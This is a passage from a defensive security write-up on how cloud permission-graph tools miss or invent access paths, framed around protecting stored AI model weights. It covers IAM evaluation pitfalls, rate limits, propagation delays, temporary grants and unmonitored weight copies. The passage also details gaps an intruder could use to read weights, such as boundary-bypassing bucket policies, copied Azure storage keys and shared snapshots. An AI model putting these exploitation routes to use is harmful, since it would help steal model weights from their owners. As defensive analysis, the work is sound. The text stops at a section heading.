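A ceiling that isn't set removes no permissions. A company can attach SCPs to its whole organization, to a group of accounts or to one account. SpecterOps explains that an action has to be allowed at every level, so S is itself the intersection of what each level allows.

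Nguyen and colleagues argue that determining a principal's permissions accurately requires considering all the layers together. For a defender, though, overlooking part of I is worse than overlooking a ceiling or a deny, because the tool then misses real access.

A tool can also miss access by applying a ceiling to the wrong principal. According to AWS, SCPs limit principals in an organization's member accounts, so they don't limit principals in the management account or outsiders such as the testing firm's review role in the example estate. If a tool applied the weights account's SCPs to the review role, it might drop an edge for access that AWS would allow.

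Whoever assumes a role can pass a session policy, which narrows the role's permissions for that session only. This policy doesn't exist until someone assumes the role, so an offline evaluator can't read it. The evaluator can usually ignore it, though, because an intruder who assumed the role would not pass one.

### A boundary that removes one route to an administrator role

SpecterOps' deployment role is an example of this intersection. Its identity policy and its boundary both apply to all resources, but they list different actions, and the boundary stops the role from passing roles.

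| Action | Identity policy | Boundary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a function | Allows | Allows | Allowed |
| Replace a function's code | Allows | Allows | Allowed |
| Pass a role to a service | Allows | Doesn't list | Refused |
| Write logs | Doesn't list | Allows | Refused |

AWSHound therefore doesn't draw the AWS_CanPassRoleToService edge. If somebody later changes the boundary to allow passing roles, the edge will appear the next time AWSHound runs.

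The deployment role may still be dangerous, because it can replace the code of existing functions. If one of those functions runs as an administrator, the deployment role can act as that administrator without passing the function a role. SpecterOps describes this as one of the shortest routes in AWS from deploying code to acting as another role. An analyst who saw only that the role-passing edge was gone could wrongly conclude that the boundary had made the deployment role safe.

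### How the resource's own policy counts

If the resource has its own policy, the evaluation rule depends on the service and on whether the principal belongs to the same account. AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic* describes two evaluations of a request between accounts, one in each account, and both must allow it. The rules vary more within one account.

| Resource | Principal in the same account | Principal in another account |
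|---|---|---|
| Role | The trust policy must allow it, and so must the identity policy unless the trust policy names the principal | Both must allow it |
| S3 bucket or Lambda function | Either policy is enough | Both must allow it |
| KMS key | The key policy must allow it or hand the decision to identity policies; a grant can also allow it | Both sides must allow it |
| Virtual server, stored parameter, deployment template or Kubernetes cluster | The identity policy decides | AWSHound draws no edge |

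AWS's *AssumeRole* says that a user named directly in the trust policy of a role in the same account needs no identity policy to assume that role. SpecterOps, however, says that assuming a role requires both policies, even within one account. If AWSHound's code follows SpecterOps' description, the graph will lack an AWS_CanAssumeRole edge for a user who is named in the trust policy but has no identity policy allowing the action.

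This doesn't affect the step from the build role to the release role, which belong to different accounts. But suppose an engineer added an emergency user in the weights account to the release role's trust policy. The user could assume the role and read the weights, but a path search would miss this path. The AWS_Trusts edge would still be in the graph, so the defender can list those edges within each account and treat any that come from a named principal as usable access.

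A trust policy can also name an account in a form that ends in ":root". AWS says this refers to the principals in the account, not its root user. An evaluator that took the suffix literally would draw one edge, from the root user, and miss every other principal in the account whose own policies let it assume the role.

### Bucket policies that get around a permissions boundary

A permissions boundary doesn't always limit what a bucket policy grants. Dahan (2022) reports in *Diving Deeply into IAM Policy Evaluation* how two AWS engineers explained this at a conference. AWS represents a role's request as a chain of principals: the account, the role, an internal principal for the boundary, and the session. If the bucket policy allows one of these, only the policies further along the chain must also allow the request.

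| The bucket policy allows | Identity policy must also allow | Boundary must also allow |
|---|---|---|
| The account | Yes | Yes |
| The role | No | Yes |
| One session of the role | No | No |
| Everyone, on condition that the caller is the role | No | No |

This holds only within one account, and SCPs and explicit denies still apply in every case. AWS (2025) confirms the exceptions and adds that a permissions boundary also doesn't limit a bucket policy's grant to a named user, unless the boundary contains an explicit deny.

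An administrator in the example estate might give the release role a permissions boundary that leaves out S3, expecting it to stop the role from reading weights. The boundary works if the bucket policy names the role as its principal. If the policy instead names everyone and adds a condition that the caller must be the release role, the role can still read the weights. The two policies appear equivalent because each admits only the release role.

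An evaluator that applied the boundary to every grant would draw no edge in either case, which would be wrong in the second. The role would still need permission to use the encryption key. SpecterOps' article doesn't mention these exceptions to the boundary. To find the affected buckets, a defender can look for policies that name users, sessions or everyone, and check each one against the table.

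### The order of checks for an encryption key

Within one account, an administrator's identity policy is normally enough to read a bucket if nothing denies the request. But Dahan notes that even a role with AWS's AdministratorAccess policy can't use a KMS key unless the key policy allows it.

AWSHound evaluates keys in three steps and stops at the first that matches:

1. The key policy itself. If a statement matches the request directly, that settles the matter, and a deny beats an allow.
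2. Delegation to the account. If the key policy gives the account broad authority over the key, an allow in the principal's identity policy is enough, and a deny there blocks access.
3. KMS grants. A grant can authorize the operations it lists, and AWSHound records the grant's constraints on the edge.

The release role in the example estate gets its permission to decrypt from its own identity policy, so the weights key must delegate authority to the weights account. As a result, anyone who can edit identity policies in that account can give a role permission to decrypt, which the key policy doesn't show. If the company replaced the delegation with a statement naming the release role, editing identity policies would no longer be enough to grant that permission.

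An evaluator that began with identity policies would make the opposite mistake for some keys. Dahan quotes the policy of a key that AWS manages for Lambda. The policy lets every principal in the account decrypt with the key if the request comes through Lambda. These principals don't need KMS permissions of their own, so searching identity policies for decryption rights would miss them.

### Conditions with unknown values

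Some conditions, such as one on the caller's network address, stay unknown until somebody makes a request. A statement with several conditions applies only if all of them hold, while a condition that lists several values needs just one match. The evaluator therefore needs rules for combining an unknown with known values:

| Values | Joined by "and" | Joined by "or" |
|---|---|---|
| True, unknown | Unknown | True |
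| False, unknown | False | Unknown |
| Unknown, unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

For example, the release role's trust policy might require the caller to belong to the tooling account and to connect from the company's network. A role in the training account fails the account condition, so the evaluator can rule it out whatever its address. The build role meets the account condition, so its result depends on its address and is unknown.

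A collector can misjudge a policy condition that requires the caller to have a particular tag. It can read the tags on a role, but AWS lets a caller who has the necessary permission set tags for a session, and these override the role's own tags. If an evaluator finds the wrong tag on the role and records the condition as false, it could drop an edge that exists for a session with the right tag. It can safely rely on the role's tag only if nobody can set that tag for a session.

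Evaluators can also mishandle missing values. The AWS operator ForAllValues tests whether every value in a request is on a list, and the test passes if the request has no value. Dahan gives a bucket policy that seems to let only one role upload files but lets anyone upload them, because anonymous requests have no role name to compare. An evaluator that treated a missing value as a failed test would miss this public access.

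### Which errors each default produces

An evaluator has to do something with statements whose conditions remain unknown, and either choice can be wrong.

| Statement with an unknown condition | If the evaluator applies it | If the evaluator ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Possible false edge | Possible missing edge |
| Deny | Possible missing edge | Possible false edge |

AWSHound's choice, to keep unknown allows and drop unknown denies, gives the largest graph consistent with the policies. The opposite choices would give the smallest. Provided that the evaluator's other rules are right, what AWS would accept for any particular request lies between the two:

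smallest graph ⊆ actual access ⊆ largest graph

To show that no path exists, a defender should search the largest graph, because a path missing there is missing under every set of conditions. Someone deciding what to fix today would get fewer false alarms by searching the smallest graph.

The largest graph can include access that no request could obtain. Suppose one statement allows reading a bucket only from the office network, and another denies reading it from the same network. Evaluated separately, both conditions are unknown, so AWSHound would keep the allow and drop the deny. But the deny applies whenever the allow does, so S3 would refuse every request to read the bucket.

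Neph, a tool described in Security Risk Advisors' *Pruning Garden Paths in AWS with Neph* (2025), instead marks uncertain access with a separate kind of edge, called a lead, that an analyst still has to verify. If a trust policy names a principal but also sets conditions, Neph can draw a lead, and the analyst then runs a local policy simulator with the details of a particular request. Leads keep the uncertainty visible but leave more work for the analyst. Security Risk Advisors, a security consultancy, describes Neph as alpha software.

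### AWSHound's defaults and the weights bucket

The next table applies AWSHound's rules for unknown conditions, and its stricter rules for encryption keys, to the example estate.

| Situation | What AWSHound does | Effect on the graph |
|---|---|---|
| The release role's trust policy requires a certain network address | Keeps the allow and records the condition | The path from the build server remains; the edge is false for an intruder who can't use that address |
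| The bucket policy denies requests from outside the company's network | Drops the deny | The release role keeps its edge to the bucket; the edge is false for requests from outside |
| The collector couldn't read the weights key's policy | Assumes no access | The release role has no edge to the key, although it decrypts weights at every release |
| The key policy names a role in the training account | Doesn't evaluate the request | The training role has no edge to the key, even if its own policy also lets it decrypt |

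The errors in the first two rows at worst lead to a wasted investigation, but those in the last two can hide someone who can read the weights. An analyst who looks for principals with edges to both the bucket and the key would leave out the release role and every route to it.

Treating an unread key policy as granting no access is particularly unhelpful when someone has restricted the key. If a key policy delegates to the account, the collector can usually read it through its own identity policy, so a policy it can't read is probably strict. Strict policies tend to name the few principals who may use the key, and the defender wants to identify those principals.

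Until the defender has every key policy, it is safer to require only the edge to the bucket and assume that everyone can use the key. The results will include some principals that can't decrypt anything. To remove them, the defender can ask the key's administrators for the policy and check each principal against it, including those in other accounts.

### Inherited grants in Azure and Google Cloud

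Azure adds together a principal's role assignments on a resource and at every level above it. A condition narrows only the assignment it belongs to, so a second assignment without the condition still grants access. A deny assignment overrides all role assignments.

Google Cloud also adds together grants from the organization, folder, project and resource, so a principal left out of a bucket's policy keeps any access inherited from the project. Google checks separate deny policies before it considers the grants, and both grants and denies can have conditions. In either cloud, a collector that evaluated only the policy on a storage account or bucket would miss everyone whose access is inherited.

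### A comparison of four tools from 2021

*IAM Vulnerable*, published by the security consultancy Bishop Fox in September 2021, tested how four AWS tools handled difficult policies. The tests used a deliberately insecure AWS setup of the same name. Some test cases contained a real privilege escalation that a tool might miss, and others contained one that looked real but wouldn't work.

| Can the tool handle | PMapper | AWSPX | Cloudsplaining | Pacu | Likely error if not |
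|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions split between policies | Yes | No | No | Yes | Missing edge |
| Policies that allow everything except a list | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Missing edge |
| Chains of several roles | Yes | Yes | No | No | Missing edge |
| Limits on which resources a policy covers | Yes | Yes | No | No | False edge |
| Denies in the same policy | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | False edge |
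| Denies in a different policy | Yes | No | No | Yes | False edge |
| SCPs | Yes | No | No | No | False edge |
| Conditions | No | No | No | No | Either |

In the article's example of permissions split between policies, a principal gets the right to pass roles from one policy and the right to start servers from another. Neither policy alone allows an escalation, so a tool that examines one policy at a time misses the escalation. To test conditions, the author gave one role a condition that is always true and another a condition that is always false. None of the tools evaluated conditions fully, although PMapper let an analyst supply condition values by hand for some queries. The setup had no test case for SCPs.

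Bishop Fox also checked 31 basic escalations. PMapper supported 22 of them, Pacu 21, Cloudsplaining 19 and AWSPX 14. For the first three, the failure rates match those Hu and Khurshid reported on their public set of 31 cases. The two studies almost certainly used the same set, so their results shouldn't count as independent evidence.

These results are five years old and describe version 1.1.3 of PMapper. Bishop Fox warned that they would go out of date. In 2022, users reported on GitHub that PMapper's graph had left out a user who could assume an administrator role, and that requirements for multi-factor authentication could give misleading results.

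Newer comparisons measure different things. Datadog's 2025 comparison counted which escalations tools could detect, but didn't cover how they handled denies or conditions. Security Risk Advisors reviewed graph tools the same year and found that many only checked whether a permission appeared in a principal's identity policies, without looking for explicit denies. Its article doesn't give results for each tool. In its 2026 survey of earlier tools, SpecterOps relied mostly on descriptions and said it hadn't validated how deep PMapper's evaluation goes.

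Bishop Fox's list also leaves out permissions boundaries, bucket policies and key policies. A tool could have passed every test on the list and still been wrong about who could read an encrypted bucket.

### Policies that grant nothing

Some policies are easy to read and appear to grant access but never take effect. A collector that treats them as effective draws false edges.

Dahan describes a policy that allows a user to start virtual servers only if they are a certain size. AWS refuses every attempt, because starting a server also involves a disk, a subnet and other resources, and AWS checks each separately. A subnet has no server size, so the condition fails. An evaluator that checked only the server would wrongly draw an edge showing that the user can start one.

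Permission to pass a role can also be useless. A service can use only roles that trust it, so a principal who may pass any role to Lambda gains nothing if no role in the account trusts Lambda. Bishop Fox found that Cloudsplaining and Pacu didn't check this. It also gives the example of permission to change a policy that doesn't exist.

When a role is deleted, policy statements that name it as a principal remain but have no effect. AWS stores the role's unique ID in the policy, not just its name. Hacking the Cloud's *Why recreating an IAM role doesn't restore trust* explains that a new role with the same name has a different ID, so it doesn't inherit the trust. A collector that matched an old copy of the policy by name would wrongly connect the new role to whatever the deleted one could reach.

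By contrast, when a condition tests the caller's name, AWS compares the name itself, so a statement that names a nonexistent role has no effect until somebody creates that role. Dahan lists this as a risk when the role belongs to another account. If the weights bucket has such a statement, the defender should delete it rather than ignore it as inactive.

Cloud providers can also change their rules after a developer has written them into a tool. AWS used to let a role assume itself if its identity policy allowed this, even when its trust policy didn't mention the role. AWS has since ended this implicit trust, so a tool that still uses the old rule would wrongly draw edges from roles to themselves. Those edges do little harm because they lead nowhere new, but other outdated rules could matter more.

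AWS's own policy checker can find some policy statements that have no effect. The *IAM policy validation check reference* includes warnings for irrelevant condition keys and for allow statements that depend on tags the service doesn't support. A defender can run the checker on the policies behind a suspicious edge before investigating the rest of the path.

### What false edges cost a defender

False edges can't make a search miss a real path, but they can still lead a defender to miss one. If most of the paths to the weights bucket turn out to be blocked, analysts will start to dismiss new ones or filter out the kind of edge that produced the false paths. A team that hides every edge with a condition ends up with the same graph as a tool that drops unknown allows, and that graph omits real access as well as false paths.

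They can also lead the company to fix the wrong permissions. It might spend a week removing the deployment role's right to pass roles, which the role's boundary already blocks, while leaving the role's right to replace the code of a function that runs as an administrator.

Bishop Fox argues for keeping some false edges. It likes Pacu and Cloudsplaining partly because they list escalations that don't work yet, and it calls such an escalation a "ticking time bomb". For instance, one change to the deployment role's boundary would let it use its right to pass roles. A graph could mark these edges as blocked and record which policy blocks them. Analysts could then leave them out of daily searches and get an alert if that policy changes.

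Recording the reasons for each edge also makes mistakes easier to find. AWSHound keeps the source policies and conditions on its edges. SpecterOps asks users to report paths they don't believe, saying that a wrong edge reveals more about the evaluator than a crash does. This doesn't help correct missing edges, because users have no path to question.

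## Rate limits, propagation delays and short-lived access

People and programs change permissions while a collector reads them, so a graph can be wrong even if every read succeeds and the evaluator makes no mistakes. A sweep (one full run of the collector) takes time, so its edges come from different moments. The provider may record an administrator's permission change before enforcing it everywhere. Some access begins and ends between two sweeps.

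### How long a sweep takes

Providers limit how fast customers can call their APIs, which sets a minimum duration for a sweep. If a collector has to make N calls and the provider accepts r per second, the sweep takes at least N/r seconds. Many limits use a token bucket that holds up to b tokens and refills at r tokens per second, with each call using one token. A collector that starts with a full bucket can make b calls at once and needs about (N − b)/r seconds for the rest.

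Rate limits slow the collection of KMS grants because a collector has to request them one key at a time. According to AWS's *Request quotas*, an account can by default make 100 requests per second to list grants and 1,000 per second to read key policies in each Region. Listing the grants for 10,000 keys in one Region therefore takes at least 100 seconds. The collector can read the key policies during that time because the two limits are separate.

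| Read | Published limit | Shortest time for 10,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| KMS key policies | 1,000 per second | 10 seconds |
| KMS grants | 100 per second | 100 seconds |
| AWS users, roles and their policies (IAM) | No published figure | Unknown |
| Azure Resource Manager, one subscription | 250 at once, then 25 per second | 6.5 minutes |
| Azure storage accounts, one subscription and region | 800 per 5 minutes | About an hour |
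| Microsoft Graph, members of a group | 8,000 units per 10 seconds, at 3 units per call | About 40 seconds |

The Azure limits come from Microsoft's *Understand how Azure Resource Manager throttles requests*. Requests to list storage accounts have a lower limit than the one in the table, 100 per five minutes. The Graph figure is for tenants with more than 500 users, and Microsoft sets lower limits for smaller ones. Microsoft limits requests for conditional access policies, which control how users may sign in, to one per second for the whole tenant. AzureHound doesn't read these policies, but a collector that did could spend most of its sweep reading them.

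Real sweeps take longer than these minimums. The KMS limit covers requests from every principal in the account, including those that AWS services make on the customer's behalf, so a collector that used the whole limit would leave none for other programs. At a tenth of the limit, collecting the grants on 10,000 keys would take about 17 minutes.

AWS describes several token buckets that limit IAM requests but doesn't give their sizes. One of them groups requests by the account from which the caller assumed a role, so a central collector can reach a limit even if it makes only one call in each account. AWS gives the example of a fictional company that reads the IAM configuration of 1,000 accounts in parallel every hour. Many of its requests fail, and other security teams start to see errors too. AWS advises spreading the reads over 24 hours, at about 41 accounts an hour. A collector that follows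 this advice can read the data for two edges in the same graph almost a day apart.

The 15 minutes that SpecterOps reports for an organization of more than 500 accounts covers only processing, not the time AWSHound spent reading those accounts.

### Two edges from different moments

In the example estate, the path from the build role to the weights depends on two permissions. The tooling account holds the build role's permission to assume the release role, and the weights account holds the release role's permission to read the bucket. Suppose the collector reads the tooling account at 09:00 and the weights account at 09:20, and the release role trusts the build role throughout.

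| Time | A path that never existed | A path that the sweep misses |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00, collector reads the tooling account | The build role may assume the release role | The build role may not assume the release role |
| 09:05 | An engineer removes that permission | An engineer adds that permission |
| 09:15 | The engineer lets the release role read the bucket | The engineer stops the release role from reading the bucket |
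| 09:20, collector reads the weights account | The release role may read the bucket | The release role may not read the bucket |
| Result in the graph | Both edges, forming a path | Neither edge |
| Actual access | The two permissions never existed together | The path was open from 09:05 to 09:15 |

The missed path had closed by the time the sweep ended, so the graph correctly showed no path at 09:20. But a sweep can also miss uninterrupted access. Suppose the company replaces the release role with a new role in the tooling account. The collector reads the tooling account first. An engineer then creates the new role, gives it access to the bucket and the key, and deletes the old role, all before the collector reads the weights account. At least one role could read the weights at every moment, but the graph contains neither role. The new role would appear only as a name in the bucket policy,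 with no matching node in the graph.

To check for this, the defender can search CloudTrail for permission changes between the collector's first and last reads. If there were none, the AWS edges all describe the same state. Otherwise, the defender can read the affected accounts again.

### What a throttled collector leaves out

Providers throttle callers who exceed a limit by rejecting their further requests for a while. KMS, for example, returns a ThrottlingException even if the request is otherwise valid (AWS, 2025). A collector can respond by retrying, skipping the item, or stopping and writing what it has read so far.

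If a throttled collector waits long enough between retries, the only effect is a longer sweep. AWS's Java SDK waits 500 milliseconds by default, and AWS recommends at least one second when throttling persists. AWS also warns developers not to add their own retries to the SDK's, because that can make throttling worse. Azure Resource Manager includes the number of seconds to wait in its response. If the collector retries sooner, Azure rejects the request and sets a new waiting time.

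When a collector skips an item, the graph can lose edges. SpecterOps' description of AWSHound doesn't mention throttling, but AWSHound uses AWS's library for its credentials, so it probably also gets the library's automatic retries. If the retries ran out while AWSHound was reading the policy of the key that encrypts the weights, the graph would show that nobody can decrypt them, because AWSHound treats a missing key policy as granting no access.

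It is less clear how Cartography, PMapper and AzureHound handle throttling. After each run, a defender can search the log for "Rate exceeded", ThrottlingException and the status code 429, which Azure and Microsoft Graph use for throttled requests. The defender can also compare the number of keys the collector listed with the number whose grants it read. This works even if the collector logs nothing, as long as its output distinguishes a key with no grants from one whose grants it never read.

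### Changes that take time to reach every server

A large cloud service keeps copies of its permission records on many servers. When an administrator changes a permission, some servers keep using the old version until the change reaches them. Engineers call this eventual consistency. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* attributes the delay to copying between servers and Regions, and to caches that keep old data until it expires. AWS doesn't say how long the delay can last, but Sonrai Security's *Fighting Eventual Consistency-Based Persistence* puts it at a few seconds.

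| Change | Time to take effect |
|---|---|
| AWS user, group, role or policy | A few seconds, according to Sonrai Security; AWS gives no figure |
| Azure role assignment | Up to 10 minutes |
| New condition on an Azure role assignment | Up to 5 minutes |
| Data access through a built-in Azure role at a management group | Possibly several hours |
| Group or role membership of an Azure managed identity | Possibly several hours, with caches that last about 24 hours |
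| Google Cloud policy | Typically 2 minutes, potentially 7 or longer |
| Membership of a Google group | Typically several minutes, potentially hours or longer |

The figure for new conditions comes from Microsoft's *Troubleshoot Azure role assignment conditions*, and the other Azure figures come from Microsoft's *Troubleshoot Azure RBAC*. The Google figures come from Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*.

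When an administrator grants access, a collector may read the new policy before the provider enforces it, so the graph shows a false edge for a few minutes. The graph can also miss an edge after an administrator removes access, because the record disappears while some servers still accept the principal's requests. Google Cloud notes that removing someone from a group generally takes longer to propagate than adding them, so missing edges, the more harmful error, also tend to last longer.

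Suppose a contractor in the example estate has the Storage Blob Data Reader role through a management group. An administrator removes the assignment at noon and the collector runs at 12:30. The output contains no assignment for the contractor, but Azure might let them download the weights for several more hours. If the administrator had assigned the role on the storage account, Microsoft's documented delay would be 10 minutes at most. This is a good reason to use the lowest possible level when assigning roles that can read weights.

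A collector could allow for these delays by keeping an edge for some time after the grant disappears. Periodic sweeps show only that the grant disappeared since the previous sweep, so the collector should start counting from the first sweep in which the grant is missing. Ten minutes would be enough for most Azure role assignments, but a managed identity that gets its access through a group would need a day or more. AWS documents no upper limit, so a company would have to choose its own margin.

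Reads can be out of date too. If an administrator removes someone's Azure role assignment and then lists that person's assignments in PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line tool, the removed one can still appear for about 10 minutes because PowerShell caches the list. Microsoft recommends listing all the assignments in the subscription and filtering them instead. In AWS, a new grant may not be visible from every endpoint straight away, so a collector could read the old policy and miss the grant until the next sweep.

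Attackers can exploit propagation delays, so a company that removes someone's access during an incident shouldn't assume the access has ended just because the permission graph no longer shows it.

### How long deleted Google keys kept working

The security company Aikido measured one of these delays for Google API keys, which programs use to call services such as Gemini, Google's AI model. Leon's *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* describes ten trials, which Aikido published in May 2026. In each trial, Leon created a key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests per second until none had succeeded for several minutes.

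The delay ranged from nearly 8 minutes to nearly 23, with a median of about 16. The failure rate didn't rise steadily, and it varied widely between trials. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. Google's console had already removed the key from view and displayed a message that the key could no longer make requests, so a defender who read the list of keys would have found nothing wrong.

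Ten trials are too few to establish the worst case, and Leon notes that a higher request rate might have produced longer delays. He recommends assuming that a key still works for 30 minutes after it is deleted and monitoring the project's API traffic during that time. Google closed his report without a fix, and he takes this to mean that Google considers the delay a known property of the system.

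The result matters less for stored weights than it seems from the headline figure. Leon also tested keys for Google service accounts, the identities that can hold permissions on a bucket, and found that they stopped working in about 5 seconds. A newer kind of Gemini key took about a minute. The delay depends on the type of credential, so a defender can't assume that one measurement applies to all of a provider's keys.

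### Access that begins and ends between sweeps

Some companies give engineers sensitive permissions only for as long as a task takes. This limits what an intruder can do with a stolen account, but it also makes the permissions harder for a collector to find.

Suppose sweeps are instantaneous and happen every P hours, and a grant lasts L hours, where L is shorter than P. The grant is equally likely to begin at any point between two sweeps. The next sweep finds it only if it begins within the last L hours before that sweep, which has probability L/P. The chance of missing it is therefore:

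P(missed) = 1 − L/P

For a one-hour grant and a daily sweep, this is 23/24, or about 96%.

| Length of grant | Daily sweep | Sweep every 6 hours | Hourly sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 99% missed | 96% missed | 75% missed |
| 1 hour | 96% missed | 83% missed | None missed |
| 8 hours | 67% missed | None missed | None missed |

The chance of detecting short-lived access rises slowly with repeated grants. If an engineer receives ten one-hour grants at unrelated times, the chance that daily sweeps miss all of them is (23/24)¹⁰, or about 65%.

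The formula can overstate the chance of finding a short-lived grant. A collector that runs at 3 a.m. will miss every one-hour grant that engineers receive during office hours. Running each day's sweep at a random time would restore the 1-in-24 chance of finding one. A slow sweep is also more likely to miss a path that needs two temporary edges. If both edges exist for the same hour and the collector reads them 20 minutes apart, both reads have to fall within that hour, so a randomly timed daily sweep finds the path only 1 time in 36.

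In AWS, access can also outlast the grant. AWS checks whether a principal may assume a role when the session starts, and removing that permission later doesn't end the session. According to AWS, a session lasts one hour by default and up to 12 hours if the role's settings allow it. Suppose an engineer is given permission for one hour to assume the release role and starts a session near the end of that hour. A sweep after the hour would find no edge from the engineer to the role, but the engineer could still read the weights for up to 12 more hours. The defender can check CloudTrail for sessions that began recently enough to still be active, given the role's maximum session length. Setting that maximum to one hour would limit the extra access to one hour.

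### Edges for access that someone could activate

A collector can identify temporary access even when it is inactive if it can read the standing record that makes the access possible. With Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management, an engineer might be eligible for a role for months but activate it for only an hour at a time. A daily sweep would miss 23 out of 24 activations but find the eligibility every time. Google Cloud's counterpart is Privileged Access Manager, which became generally available in September 2024, according to Google Cloud's *IAM release notes*.

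AzureHound doesn't read eligibility for the infrastructure roles that give access to storage, so the defender has to read those assignments separately. Adding them as edges would close most of the gap. Each edge would show access that the engineer doesn't have until they activate the role, but it would correctly show that the company has to trust the engineer, or whoever approves the activation.

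Eligibility edges don't cover grants that administrators make by hand. If an administrator added a colleague to the bucket policy for an afternoon and removed the entry before the next sweep, the graph would never show the colleague's access. It would still show that the administrator could grant it, because AWSHound draws an AWS_CanPutBucketPolicy edge from anyone who can change the policy. A defender can use these edges to list everyone who could have made a temporary grant, then check CloudTrail for the grants they made.

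More frequent sweeps also help, and they don't have to cover every account. A company with 1,000 accounts may be unable to read them all every hour, but it can read the weights bucket's policy, the key's policy and the key's grants every five minutes with a handful of requests. Those reads would find nearly every direct grant that lasted an hour. Finding who could reach the principals named in those grants would still depend on the slower sweep of the other accounts.

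## Which gaps could hide a path to stored model weights?

A four-second delay in removing someone's access and a storage key that never expires are both gaps in a permission graph, but they don't put model weights at equal risk. The risk depends on where the gap leads, how long it stays open, what else a thief would need, and where the developer stores the weights.

### Where developers keep weights

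AI developers publish little about where they store model weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security measures introduced with its model Claude Opus 4. It mentions restricted storage locations and secure computing environments that hold the weights, but doesn't name the services involved. It also sets security requirements for partners that host Anthropic's models, so some copies are probably in other companies' systems.

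The most detailed public list of environments where a developer has to protect weights comes from RAND (2024), a study for which the research organization interviewed about 30 experts. The study lists five environments but doesn't match them to cloud services, so the second column below is inference.

| Environment | Likely weight stores |
|---|---|
| Training | Shared file systems, server disks, buckets of checkpoints, disk snapshots |
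| Research with trained models, such as fine-tuning | Research teams' buckets and storage accounts, machine-learning registries |
| Internal use of the model | Inference servers' disks, container images |
| Public API | The same, often in several Regions |
| Another organization running the model itself | That organization's own storage |

Evaluation fits best under research, which is where the example estate's Azure copy belongs.

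The number of places where a company stores weights depends partly on how strict its security is. At level 2 of RAND's five security levels, researchers may make copies that nobody tracks individually, as long as the security rules cover every copy. At level 3, the company keeps weights in a few centrally managed places, perhaps one each for training, research and production, and employees can't add more. A level 2 company may therefore be unable to list its own weight stores, and a collector can't list them for it.

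RAND also warns about copies that nobody meant to keep, such as leftover checkpoints and a researcher's temporary copy. A single such copy can defeat an otherwise thorough defence. RAND notes in a later report that a developer can centralize weights on secured servers much more easily than knowledge of how to train a model.

### Four tests for a gap

A gap is most worrying if the answers to these questions are yes, yes, yes and no:

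- Can it complete a path to weights that someone could read?
- Is it silent, so that the log and the graph look the same as if nobody had access?
- Does it last long enough for someone to find and use it?
- Does the person need a second permission, such as the right to decrypt?

The table lists the most worrying gaps first, though this order is a judgement. An asterisk marks an inference from how the services work.

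| Gap | Readable weights? | Silent? | How long it lasts | Second permission? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight store in an account the collector never queried | Yes | Yes | Until someone adds the account | Depends on the copy's encryption* |
| Azure account key, or a link signed with one | Yes | Yes | Until the company replaces the key, or the link expires | No |
| Shared file system that a workload can mount | Yes* | Yes | As long as the files and the mount exist* | File permissions may apply* |
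| Access list on Data Lake files | Yes | Yes | Until someone changes the list | No |
| Kubernetes role that leads to a cloud role | Yes, if the cloud role can read weights | Yes | Until someone changes either role | No, if the cloud role can also decrypt* |
| Escalation that the collector has no rule for | Yes, if it leads to such a role | Yes | Until someone removes a permission | No, if the role can also decrypt* |
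| Snapshot sharing list | Yes, if the disk held weights | Yes | Until someone edits the list; copies last longer | The key, if the snapshot is encrypted |
| S3 access point, Access Grant or object ACL | Yes | Yes | Until someone removes it | The key, if the company uses KMS* |
| KMS grant | Not alone | Yes | Until someone revokes it | Yes, access to the files |
| Presigned URL or user delegation SAS | Yes | Yes | Seven days at most | No* |
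| Grant made and removed between sweeps | Yes | Yes | Hours | Depends on the grant* |
| Delay after someone removes access | Yes | Yes | Usually seconds or minutes, sometimes hours | Depends on the access* |
| Account that refused the collector | Yes | No, the log has an error | Until someone fixes the role | Depends on the copy's encryption* |

The most serious gap is an account the collector never queried, because it hides every path to the copy of the weights stored there. The other gaps mostly hide one route or one group of people. Azure storage account keys rank second, because anyone who has one can read the weights without an Azure identity or permission to decrypt, and the key works until somebody replaces it.

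The tests check one gap at a time, so they understate the risk from gaps that are harmful in combination. Neither a forgotten KMS grant nor a shared encrypted snapshot exposes data by itself, but an outside account with both may be able to read the disk. This can be missed because each record passes a separate review, and the two can belong to different teams.

Temporary access may be the normal way for staff to reach weights, although it ranks low because it ends. At Anthropic, an employee who needs the weights must authenticate with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission then expires automatically. As with eligible roles, the collector would have to read who can request access and who can approve it.

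### A shared snapshot of a checkpoint disk

Suppose a training job in the example estate saved a checkpoint to one server's disk. Before retiring the server, an engineer took a snapshot and shared it with the outside firm that was testing the model. The server is gone, but the snapshot and the sharing entry remain.

AWSHound's graph contains neither the snapshot nor an edge to it, so a search for paths from the firm to the weights finds nothing. The server's node recorded the disk's ID, but that record disappeared with the server.

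If the snapshot isn't encrypted, the firm can read the checkpoint. If it is, the firm also needs permission to use the key. The defender can check for this access by reading the snapshot's sharing list, then the key's policy and grants, but reading the company's accounts won't reveal a copy that the firm has already made.

One disk may hold only part of a large model, since developers often split checkpoints across servers, but its snapshot still isn't safe to ignore. RAND suggests that for mixture-of-experts models, which use different parts of the network for different inputs, even 25% of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. It is less sure that 1% would be useful to anyone.

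### A storage key for the Azure evaluation copy

Suppose a data analyst with no Azure identity can read and decrypt the AWS parameter in which an engineer stored the evaluation account's key.

| Source | What it shows |
|---|---|
| AWSHound | An edge from the analyst to the parameter, which path search ignores |
| BloodHound's Azure graph | No analyst, and no node for the storage account |
| Azure role assignments | No role for the analyst |
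| Actual access | The analyst can read every blob in the account, including the weights |

Everything in the first three rows is correct. Even if SpecterOps added storage nodes to BloodHound, the graph would still need an edge from an AWS parameter to an Azure account, and drawing that edge would require knowing what the parameter contains.

The key policy on the weights bucket doesn't protect the evaluation copy, because that copy is a separate file in another cloud. Azure's encryption doesn't stop the analyst either, since Azure decrypts blobs for any request it accepts.

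The evaluation team might save money by keeping a compressed copy of the model that stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. A defender should treat that copy as seriously as the original, because RAND reports that 4-bit versions perform decently. The defender can first check whether the storage account accepts shared keys, because the copied key won't work if it doesn't.

### A workload that can mount the shared file system

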